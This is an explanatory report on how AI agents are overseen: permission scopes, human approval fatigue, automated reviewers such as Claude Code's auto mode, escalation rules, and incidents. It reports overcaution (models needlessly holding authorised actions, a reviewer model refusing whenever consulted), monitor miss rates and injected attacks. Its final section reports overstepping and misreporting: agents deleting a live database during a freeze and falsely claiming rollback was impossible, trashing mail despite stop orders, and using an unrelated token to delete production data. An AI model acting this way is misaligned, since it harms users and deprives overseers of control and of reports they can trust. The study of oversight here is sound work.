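Narrower permissions help. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues point out that ordinary authorization lets an agent use a bank's transfer function for any transfer, even if the user only asked it to send $100 to Bob. They propose authorizing only the operations that the user's request implies. That would stop a transfer to a stranger, but if the request is "pay Bob what I owe him", the agent has to find the amount elsewhere, perhaps in an invoice that is wrong. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that a manipulated prompt could produce a broader permission than the user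 intended.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes whether a policy expresses what the user meant to delegate from whether the agent's actions follow that policy. A gateway can check only the second. If a user's policy wrongly includes the whole customer database, the gateway will still allow the agent to access all of it.

Harm can also come from a series of actions that are each acceptable. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential price list and to email suppliers, but it shouldn't email suppliers after reading the list. Tallam's system can track what an agent has read and block outside messages for the rest of the session. But such a simple rule would also stop the agent from sending a client their own confidential contract.

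Podala Narasimha lists harmful actions that comply with policy among the risks the Kubernetes design doesn't remove. The gateway can confirm that a restart is permitted and that an engineer has approved it, but the engineer has to notice if the fault is actually in the database.

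## Approval by people and by automated checks

An approval step holds an agent's action until a reviewer allows it, so the reviewer can stop a harmful action that the access limits would let through. A person who approves an action also gives the agent permission to take it. If an agent proposes adding $12 of travel insurance to a booking and the traveler clicks "allow", the agent may buy it, even though the original request didn't mention insurance.

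### Why people approve almost everything

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the figure at 93%. A careful reviewer would also approve most requests, because most are for routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts a task. A user may reject a safe plan because they want a different design, so this figure doesn't measure how often people catch dangerous actions. It does suggest that people read and disagree when the question seems worth their time. A plan usually covers a whole piece of work and describes what the agent intends to do, while a permission request may show a single line of code and be the fortieth that afternoon.

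Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. It is partly a reasonable response to how rarely reading a request helps prevent harm. If one request in 500 is harmful and each takes ten seconds to read, a careful user spends about 83 minutes reading for every harmful action they could stop. Many users would rather stop reading, or write the broad allow-rules described earlier so that the requests no longer appear.

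### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic measured how often people notice a dangerous permission request. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study and being evaluated, but they didn't know on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

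The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. This breakdown is inferred from the published totals.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

These testers had refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so adding them as a second check would have made almost no difference.

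People also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session: about 17% of those that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. Auto mode's catch rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different groups of testers, and differences between the groups may explain some of the drop. Fatigue is still the most likely explanation for most of it.

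The main reason for caution is that the testers were not working on their own code. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, so even more testers might have missed a subtler one. Anthropic also paid for the study and sells the product that did well in it. The experiment is good evidence that people miss most dangerous commands in a stream of routine ones, but 13.6% is a poor estimate for any particular team.

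The 89% figure also does not measure how often auto mode would have blocked harmless commands in the same sessions, and a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

### When people do better

People caught far more in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 attempted actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6% of these seven.

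Several differences from the coding study could explain the higher figure. Participants made 18 decisions rather than dozens, and they read plain descriptions instead of code. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants often had a reason to refuse. The misses were also more debatable. For example, most participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the assigned task but something many travelers would welcome.

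Asking fewer questions did not help in this study. For a second group, an automated reviewer allowed eight actions and left ten to the user, including all seven that were out of bounds. Participants blocked 53.9% of the out-of-bounds actions, slightly less than those who answered all 18 requests. A third group set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which put off most of the decisions. They then approved two-thirds of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about, and blocked about 40% overall. Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment had ended, which makes that comparison a little weaker.

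*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and argues that too many requests can reduce safety. The tester study's rates allow a rough illustration. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests in a session, with one dangerous request in each half. A person who reviews them all, catching 17% of dangerous requests in the first half and 5% in the second, stops an average of 0.22 dangerous actions. If software instead selects the 20 requests it rates riskiest, and includes each dangerous one 80% of the time, a person who still catches 17% of those they review stops 0.27. Reviewing fewer requests is slightly safer in this example, but most dangerous actions still get through. The selection helps much more if the software blocks the selected actions itself.

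### How Claude Code's auto mode works

In auto mode, an automated reviewer, instead of the user, decides whether to allow most risky actions. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on those plans.

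Not every action goes to the reviewer. According to the March description, the harness sorts them as follows.

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, go ahead. So do actions that match a narrow allow-rule the user has written.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, on the reasoning that users can inspect them later through version control, which records changes to the code.
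3. The reviewer checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools, changes to files elsewhere on the computer and the launch of another agent.

The review has two stages. In the first, a model instructed to block when in doubt gives a quick yes or no without writing out any reasoning. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the model blocks an action, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. This saves time and money because only a small share of actions reach the slower second stage.

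The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results the tools return, which might contain an attacker's instructions. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text. When Anthropic showed the reviewer both the explanations and the results, it got worse at catching agents that overstepped. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, it missed fewer of these cases but blocked actions that the user had plainly requested.

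This design withholds some relevant information from the reviewer. Suppose a user writes "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared cluster of computers. The agent looks up the running jobs and picks the one with the closest name. The reviewer receives the request and a command to cancel job abc123, but not the list that shows whose job it is. Under Anthropic's rules, the reviewer should block the command because the user never named that job. Since March, Anthropic has given the reviewer a few more facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

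When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. It can also ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If a program started the session and nobody is present to ask, it stops.

Mistaken blocks should rarely trigger the fallback. In Anthropic's March test, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, an agent would take about 5,000 ordinary actions to get 20 mistaken blocks. Three mistaken blocks in a row would be extremely unlikely if they were independent, but an agent that keeps trying versions of the same command could reach three in a row much sooner. Either way, a person should probably look at what the agent is doing.

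### Error rates and real sessions

In its March test, Anthropic used three sets of actions: 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its employees' work, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the employee wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
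| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode usable by removing most of the mistaken blocks, but it also lets through more than twice as many overreaching actions as the first stage alone. A company that cared more about safety than about avoiding interruptions could prefer something closer to the first stage.

The 17% is about nine of 52 cases, which is consistent with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. The set contains only overreach that somebody noticed, since each case came from a session in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterward. The reviewer could do better or worse on cases that nobody noticed.

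In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent would overwrite the project's shared history. The request was related to the action but didn't authorize it. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions and found no fix that was worth its side effects. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a step backward for someone who carefully checks every action.

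Anthropic later compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It started with sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model then scored each session for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

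Unlike the testers, these users were doing real work, but they had chosen their own settings and tasks. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur about six times per 10,000 manual sessions and seven times per 10,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would lose its advantage. Anthropic's article doesn't give the flagging rates. The comparison therefore supports the tester study's result but isn't strong evidence by itself.

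Outside testers have also tried deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, placed artificial attacks in records of real coding work, and Anthropic used the results to improve the reviewer. The reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Anthropic had seen and a set it had not, taken together. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent through planted instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The reviewer accounts for little of this result, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models without it.

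### Why an independent test found 81% missed

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favorable result for auto mode. The researchers wrote 128 requests for routine operations work, such as canceling old jobs, restarting services and deleting out-of-date files. Many requests were deliberately vague about which items the agent should touch. Each had a reference answer listing the permitted items, and any action that changed something else counted as unsafe. Claude Code attempted 253 changes, of which 142 were unsafe, and 115 of those went ahead, a miss rate of 81%.

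Part of the difference from 17% comes from what the test counted. Ninety-three of the changes were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review, and 51 of those were unsafe. A user can usually reverse such edits in ordinary programming, but in this benchmark the files recorded which jobs and stored objects existed, so an edit could have the same effect as deleting a job or object. Of the 91 unsafe actions the reviewer checked, it missed 64, or 70%. It also blocked 32% of the safe actions it checked.

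Most of the remaining difference comes from the requests. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden items side by side, such as two jobs with nearly identical names but different owners. They called this a stress test and said its result does not contradict Anthropic's, which came from ordinary work.

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) identified the main cause in a follow-up study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, whose automated reviewers missed 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. For example, the request might say to delete old files, while the reference answer permitted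 deleting only files owned by Alex.

The researchers then added one sentence to each request that stated the permitted environment, owner and part of the software. When the reviewers judged the same actions again, the miss rates fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and 20% to 26% for Codex. The reviewers also blocked fewer permitted actions. Using a stronger model as the reviewer had not reliably helped. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer whenever the second stage consulted it, and the software treats a refusal as a block, which is the only reason the model appeared to miss almost nothing.

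Here is how the results for Claude Code compare.

| What the reviewer had to catch | Missed |
|---|---|
| Artificial attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous planted commands | 11% |
| Real overreach by agents at Anthropic | 17% |
| Out-of-scope changes on vague requests, April | 81% |
| The same, counting only actions it checked | 70% |
| Out-of-scope changes on vague requests, November | 42% to 67% |
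| The same actions, with the scope stated | 8% |

The November figure is a range because the reviewer was asked about the same 24 actions three times and missed 10, 13 and 16 of them. A small test of an automated reviewer can give quite different results from one run to the next.

The reviewer lacked information because the requests were vague, but it was also too willing to fill in the missing instructions. Under Anthropic's own rules, anything the user hasn't authorized is forbidden, and "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them. A reviewer that followed those rules strictly would have blocked many of these actions or had the agent ask the user.

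Missing instructions are probably easier to fix. When Yang and colleagues ran the complete tasks again with the scope stated, none of the three agents attempted a single out-of-scope action in 384 runs, so the reviewers had nothing to catch. However, the added sentences came from the reference answers and were always complete and correct. The study didn't test whether real users would write equally good instructions.

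Stating the scope also left one problem unsolved in Codex, whose reviewer rates both how well the user authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one run, the reviewer approved 16 of the 30 medium-risk actions it had recognized as poorly authorized, usually because the harm seemed small or reversible. That reasoning is defensible for a thumbnail, but a company that wants its limits enforced would need to tell the reviewer that low risk can't replace permission.

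### Approving plans instead of actions

A person can oversee an agent's work before it starts, as it happens or afterward. The software developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result.

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people oversee agents on live websites using four strategies. The strategies differed in how they divided decisions between the user and the agent and in how closely they involved the user. Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but users of those strategies were not correspondingly better at stepping in to correct such actions once they were visible.

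This is probably because reviewing a plan is a different task from watching the agent carry it out. Suppose an agent plans to compare three hotels, choose the cheapest and book it. A user who reads this plan can add "only if I can cancel for free", and the agent will avoid the wrong booking. The same user may still not notice when the agent selects the wrong dates on the fifth page. Chen and colleagues found that a stop button was not enough, because whether people intervened depended partly on whether the interface made it clear that a risky moment needed their judgment.

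No strategy was best on every measure of user opinion, and with 48 people the study could easily have missed moderate differences. Even so, its main result fits the other evidence. Users reject plans far more often than single actions, and agents given an explicit scope stayed within it. A plan is a natural place to state that scope. An automated reviewer can check actions more easily against "delete files in the test folder that Alex created before June" than against "delete old files".

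Approving a plan can't replace every later approval, because the agent may learn something that changes the plan or carry out a sound plan badly. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends previews or explicit confirmation for high-impact actions, while low-risk navigation may need only a log and a check afterward. In the hotel example, the user would approve the plan and then see the dates, price and cancellation terms once more before paying, but the agent wouldn't need to ask before opening each page.

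Watching an agent continuously is harder to sustain. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped the reasoning that agents display because reading it took too much time or attention. One said that following it closely would turn a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

### Reviewing afterward and sampling

Reviewing finished work interrupts the agent least, but it suits only work that someone can correct before it does harm. It is also harder than it seems. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic tests provided. The instructions had warned participants that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect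 in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39%.

Reviewers rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, so a manager can't identify weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are. Time was a better guide, since people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But fixing a defect also takes time, so requiring a minimum review time might slow reviews without improving them.

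A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, though not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the tests had failed in the task just before, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but the pattern is similar to the one in the tester study, where people stopped looking for danger after a run of harmless requests.

Better records of the agent's work may only speed up review. In user studies of an agent that operates a computer, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that an improved display of the agent's steps helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but didn't make their final answers much more accurate. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that the agent may have written the summary the reviewer relies on, and that a short summary can leave out the decisive step. For a database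 repair, the reviewer should look at the changed records as well as the agent's account of them.

When there is too much work to review properly, a company can check a random sample. Suppose an agent files 1,000 expense claims a week and puts 20 of them in the wrong category. A reviewer who checks 100 at random, and spots 90% of the errors among them, has about an 85% chance of finding at least one. After two weeks the chance is about 98%. The company can then correct the cause. This matters more with copies of one agent, because they tend to repeat the same mistake. The reviewer also has time to read each sampled claim, unlike someone who must approve all 1,000.

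If only one of the 1,000 claims contained a mistake, the same sample would reveal it about 9% of the time, and by then the agent would already have filed that claim. Sampling is therefore a poor safeguard against a single disastrous action. Anthropic advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems, even with auto mode on.

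## Rules for when an agent must stop and ask

With approval prompts and random samples, a person or a program chooses which actions to check. An escalation rule gives part of that job to the agent. "Ask if you're unsure" is an incomplete escalation rule because it doesn't specify what counts as unsure, whom to ask or what to do if no answer comes.

### The parts of a rule

The trigger is the condition that makes the agent stop. Software can check some triggers, such as a payment over $100, and stop the agent even if the model overlooks them. Others, such as "the customer seems confused about what they are buying", depend on the model's judgment, and no program will catch the cases the model misses.

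The rule should also name who receives the question. The person talking to the agent is often the wrong choice. A customer can't approve their own refund, and a developer may have no authority over another team's database. The recipient needs the authority to approve the action and enough knowledge of the work to recognize when to refuse it.

An agent's question should state the exact action it wants to take, why that action needs a decision, and what evidence the agent has found. Otherwise the recipient must reconstruct the task or approve the action without understanding it.

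The last part covers what happens if nobody answers. Singapore's framework suggests refusing by default, which is sensible for payments and deletions but poor for an urgent security fix. The rule for that case should name a second person or a safe temporary step. Tallam lists six responses that are more flexible than allowing or denying an action: pausing, escalating, narrowing the agent's permissions, modifying the action, deferring it until some condition is met, and rolling it back. For example, an agent that gets no answer about emailing a new price list could save the email as a draft.

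### Asking for permission and asking for a fact

An agent that needs permission must ask someone with the authority to give it, but an agent that needs a fact can ask anyone who knows it.

Pochampally's *DelegationBench*, from October 2026, tests the two separately. Each of its 156 short scenarios gives a model an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model chooses to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Ten models from five families judged every scenario five times.

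Twelve of the scenarios left out, by design, a fact the agent needed. The ten models asked for it 600 times out of 600. They were much less consistent about asking for permission.

In a follow-up test, whenever one of eight models stopped during a task to ask a question, it received the reply "Yes, go ahead with that action." The models then took the action after 117 of 120 simple permission questions. They acted less often when they had mixed a request for permission with a request for information (75%), offered alternatives (65%) or asked about timing (33%). A yes doesn't answer a question like "Should I send it now or on Monday?" An escalation rule should therefore have the agent collect the facts first, then ask for permission with a yes-or-no question.

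### What makes models ask

Ninety-six of the scenarios form 48 matched pairs. The two scenarios in each pair are meant to differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone can undo the action, or whether other people will see the result. Each feature has 12 pairs. Three computer science students who had not helped build the benchmark also labeled every scenario.

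| Change within the pair | Change in how often models acted, in percentage points | Change in how often the students' majority would act |
|---|---|---|
| The user didn't request the action | −78 to −100 | −8 |
| A mistake would cost more | 0 to −65 | −10 |
| Nobody can undo the action | −17 to −63 | −10 |
| Other people will see the result | +2 to −17 | 0 |

The models nearly ruled out actions the user hadn't requested, while the students considered them a judgment call. When a user asked only for a review of calendar conflicts, every model became unwilling to move the meeting, but most students would still have let the agent move it. Across all the pairs about requests, the share of student votes for acting fell from 81% when the user had requested the action to 53% when the user hadn't.

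The models' decisions did not depend on who would see the result, and this finding is harder to interpret. In each of those scenarios, most of the students favored acting, so the test may not have included a case that called for asking. A company that wants its agent to check before posting in public should still tell it to, since these models are unlikely to do so otherwise.

The figures for cost and reversibility are less reliable because 13 of those 24 pairs also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Excluding those 13 pairs raises Claude Opus 4.8's response to higher stakes from 65 points to 100 and lowers GPT-5.6 Sol's from 42 to 12.

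The students didn't agree closely enough to provide a correct answer for every case. All three chose the same response in 79 scenarios, two of the three agreed in 70, and all three differed in seven. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.54 on whether the agent should act and 0.44 on which of the four responses it should give. Three technically trained students are also a small and unusual sample of the people who use agents. But colleagues in one company could easily disagree as much, and an agent can't satisfy all of them if they each read its rule differently. Before writing the rule, a manager could have several of them label twenty realistic cases, then settle any disagreements.

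A model that matches people's labels may not be weighing the right things. Pochampally wrote a crude keyword rule that asks for permission when certain risk words appear outside the instruction. It agreed with the students' majority on 69% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only nine of the 48 pairs. Rewording the test question without changing its meaning also changed how often one small model chose to act by 52.5 percentage points, though Claude Opus 4.8 never shifted by more than 4.2.

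### Judging an action and carrying it out

In the main test, models only judged actions proposed by someone else. Pochampally then gave them 48 of the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. The models could always ask the user, but every one did so less often than when judging. The rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the most cautious when judging, from 32.5% to 20% for Claude Sonnet 5, and only from 19.2% to 15.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

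The cause isn't clear because several things changed at once. The model no longer saw a proposed action, it had to construct its own, and the instructions didn't mention permission. An agent that constructs its own action could also choose a safer one that doesn't require asking. That probably explains little of the drop, since two reviewers estimated that about 95% of the calls to the proposed tool did what the original proposal would have done.

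When asked whether it would check before taking an action, an agent may say yes more often than it actually checks. A company should instead give the agent the task in a test system with working tools and count how often it stops to ask. This matters partly because agents that ask first tend to take fewer unauthorized actions.

### Written rules compared with general instructions

Models did far better when the right decision followed from an explicit rule. Pochampally tested three models on 96 invented cases. One rule let the agent reschedule a meeting if every attendee was an employee, unless the meeting was in a protected time slot. The models scored between 97.3% and 100% on balanced accuracy, which averages how often they acted when they should have and how often they asked when they should have. No model attempted an action that needed approval. All six wrong decisions were needless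 questions, asked when a case mentioned a detail, such as a legal hold, that the rule didn't treat as a reason to ask.

The same models also made every decision correctly at 17 points taken from a retail test, where the policy required an agent to get the customer's confirmation before canceling an order or changing an address or payment method. In a related study, models from five families acted without approval in only two of 600 runs where a standing policy required it. In 268 runs where the user had just refused an action, no model took it.

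Even the lowest-scoring model on the invented cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored 97.3%. This same model almost stopped asking when it had to carry out ambiguous tasks, so a general inability to follow rules does not explain its failure to ask. Writing down the conditions that matter is therefore more sensible than telling the agent to be careful.

The cases with explicit rules were new, though, so nobody has shown that adding a rule to the original ambiguous tasks would have restored the missing questions. The test also supplied every fact the rule depended on. In real work, an agent has to find out whether all the attendees are employees, and it may not notice that one is a contractor. A good trigger therefore depends on facts the agent can look up. "Ask if the order is more than 30 days old" is easier to follow than "ask if the request seems unreasonable."

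### Needless questions

An agent can also ask too often. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tested models on 106 workplace scenarios, in which a model decided whether a proposed action should go ahead or wait for review. The right answer was to proceed in 56 and to hold in 50. Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the models wrongly held 28.1% of authorized actions and wrongly allowed 1.0% of unsafe ones.

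Many of the hardest scenarios contained a warning sign that other evidence had already resolved. In a case based on Australia's Robodebt scandal, an agent was about to send debt notices to 12,400 people although a legal review had found the method unlawful. Every model held the notices. In a reversed version, the agent was about to send one notice to one person, with signed confirmation of the legal authority, the person's eligibility and due process. The model held that notice too in 24 of the 30 combinations. In a scenario modeled on complaints about the Apple Card, no model approved a credit limit increase that had passed its fairness checks.

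Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, ten of them unsafe, and a screening model wrongly flags 28.1% of the safe actions and misses 1.0% of the unsafe ones. It would send about 288 actions to a person, of which about ten would be unsafe. The reviewer would see about 28 harmless actions for each dangerous one, which is close to the conditions in which people stop reading the requests.

The exact rates depend on how Serdar and Mertayak built the test. They chose the labels themselves, and replacing these with the majority view of three other people gives 41.1% and 0.36%. Leaving out 17 scenarios in which their software had automatically added a risk flag gives 19.4% and 1.25%. The imbalance remains in both cases, but the two kinds of scenario were not matched for difficulty, and most of the unsafe actions either resembled famous disasters or were simple control cases.

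The instructions may also have encouraged the models to hold. They told the models to ask only when an action was materially risky, but listed "external", "sensitive" and "protected" among the signs of risk. A debt notice is still external and sensitive after it has passed every check, so a model could reasonably have read the list as a reason to stop. The study didn't try other wordings.

The models in Pochampally's study held back in 19% to 29% of the scenarios where the students would have acted, which is similar to the 28.1% and suggests that this part of the finding is general. But they also went ahead in 20% to 59% of the scenarios where the students would have asked or refused. Models seem good at stopping obvious disasters but much less reliable in everyday cases where permission is unclear. Making an agent more cautious overall would lead to more needless questions, so a better rule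 specifies what should make the agent stop and what evidence makes it safe to continue.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

A company's escalation rule adds to guidance the developer has already given the model. Under OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, agents should fill in details that an instruction leaves out while carefully controlling side effects, meaning consequences beyond the requested result.

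In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, compared the October 2026 version with the previous one. Under the new version, the model should check with the user when it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection, or when it finds an opportunity they might want. It should ask for clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. If a request is ambiguous, the model should try to cover every reading. An agent may not need to ask whether the user wants a short summary or a full report, because it can provide both. But if "pay the supplier" could refer to either of two suppliers, it can't resolve the ambiguity by paying both.

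The document also warns against too much initiative. If a user might later regret an angry email, the model may point this out, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as the user's decision. The model also must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step to another agent.

OpenAI also now lets users explicitly override the principle that a model should control and communicate side effects, which previously only OpenAI could change. Mowshowitz regretted this, but it may make little practical difference because users could already authorize many side effects. Only OpenAI can change a separate rule that requires the model to treat side effects as real unless told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. Without that rule, an agent that wrongly believed it was in a simulation could fail to ask before acting on a live database.

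Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks. It encourages Claude to look for ways to avoid the delay, such as asking the question and continuing with other work, or making choices that people can see and reverse. It also calls for special caution before destructive actions, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the time.

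The two approaches mostly agree about what an agent should do. OpenAI's guidance concentrates on what the user would want, and Anthropic's gives more help with when to interrupt. Both leave the agent to judge the individual case, which is where models were least consistent in the benchmarks. Mowshowitz similarly criticizes OpenAI's new examples, saying that many have such obvious answers that they teach little about hard cases. The documents also describe intended rather than actual behavior. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German AI site, quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Neither developer can know how large a refund must be before a particular shop wants a manager to see it.

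### A rule for refunds

Suppose an online shop has an agent that answers customers and can pay refunds. The shop might give it this rule.

> Pay a refund without asking if the customer who placed the order requests it, delivery was within the last 30 days, the refunds requested on the order total no more than $100, the money will return to the original payment method, and the account has no open fraud alert. A closed alert is not a reason to ask. If you can't tell from the records which order or item the customer means, ask the customer. If any condition for paying fails, ask the refunds manager on duty a yes-or-no question that states the order, the amount, the condition that failed, the evidence and your recommendation. If the manager doesn't answer within four working hours, ask the deputy and tell the customer about the delay. Pay nothing until one of them says yes.

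The $100 limit should reflect what a wrong refund costs compared with the manager's time. The payment tool should itself check the conditions against the shop's records, because an agent that would ask when judging whether a refund is allowed may not ask when it is paying one. The model should work out what the customer wants and write a clear question.

Suppose a customer asks for $38 back for a kettle that arrived cracked last week. The account had a fraud alert in March, but the fraud team closed it after confirming the customer's identity. The request meets every condition, so the agent pays the refund. If the rule had said "ask about anything involving fraud", the manager would have had to repeat a check the fraud team had already done.

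Another customer writes, "Please refund the headphones." The records show a black pair for $45 and a white pair for $70, on separate orders from the same week. The agent needs a fact, so it asks the customer which pair to refund, and refunds the $70 when the customer replies "the white ones". Asking the manager for permission would have wasted the manager's time without identifying the pair.

The last request is for a $240 refund on a coat. The agent asks the manager, "May I refund $240 to the original card for the coat on order 5512? It is over the $100 limit. The coat was delivered 12 days ago, and the account has no open fraud alert. I recommend approving it." While the agent waits for a reply, the customer suggests three refunds of $80 instead. The agent declines because the limit applies to the total the customer has requested on the order. If the agent mistakenly agreed, the payment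 tool would still block the second refund, which would bring the total to $160.

The manager is out, so after four hours the agent writes to the deputy and tells the customer about the delay. The deputy approves the next morning. The agent should then pay the $240 without asking again, but not every model reliably does this. When Pochampally tested models on messages that the user had just approved, GPT-OSS asked again in nine of 15 runs and Claude in five.

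## Where agents went beyond their authority

An agent goes beyond its authority when it acts without required approval, even if no harm follows. This is a more serious mistake than asking again for approval it already has, which wastes a few minutes. A few people have described unauthorized actions in enough detail to show what the agent could access and which limit failed.

### A database deleted during a freeze

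In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing more without permission, but it deleted the contents of the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then wrote that a rollback could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried one and it worked.

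The agent could reach the live data because the app used one database for both testing and real work. The freeze was only text in the conversation, so nothing in the software enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing separate development and live databases, and a mode that enforces a freeze by letting the agent plan but not change anything.

The lasting damage was small only because Lemkin didn't believe the agent. A user who accepted its message about the rollback would have made a recoverable mistake permanent. After an accident, testing the backup or calling the hosting company is safer than relying on the agent's account of what happened.

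### An inbox too large for the instruction

Summer Yue works on AI alignment at Meta. Yue used OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a Mac mini, on a small test inbox for weeks, then connected it to a real email inbox in February 2026. Yue asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and to do nothing until told. Instead, the agent began moving hundreds of messages to the trash or the archive. Yue typed orders on a phone telling it to stop, but the agent kept going until Yue ran to the computer and shut it down.

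Yue wrote on X that this happened because the real inbox contained more text than the model could work with at once. The harness therefore condensed the earlier conversation into a summary, which left out the instruction to wait. The test inbox had never been large enough to trigger this step, so weeks of good behavior on it were weak evidence of how the agent would behave on the real one.

The agent needed only to read the mail, but it could also move and delete it. With read-only access, losing the instruction would have done no harm. The agent also lacked a stop control outside the conversation. The model has to interpret a typed "stop" like any other message, whereas a button that ends the program works regardless of what the model does next. Users can usually restore mail from the trash, so the user probably had an unpleasant afternoon but no permanent loss.

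### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

The worst of these incidents happened at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. Its founder, Crane, gives the customer's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, on a Friday in April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

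The agent searched for a credential that would let it delete the storage volume and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the company's account. The volume held the live database. Railway's system deleted the volume without requiring confirmation, and the whole operation took nine seconds.

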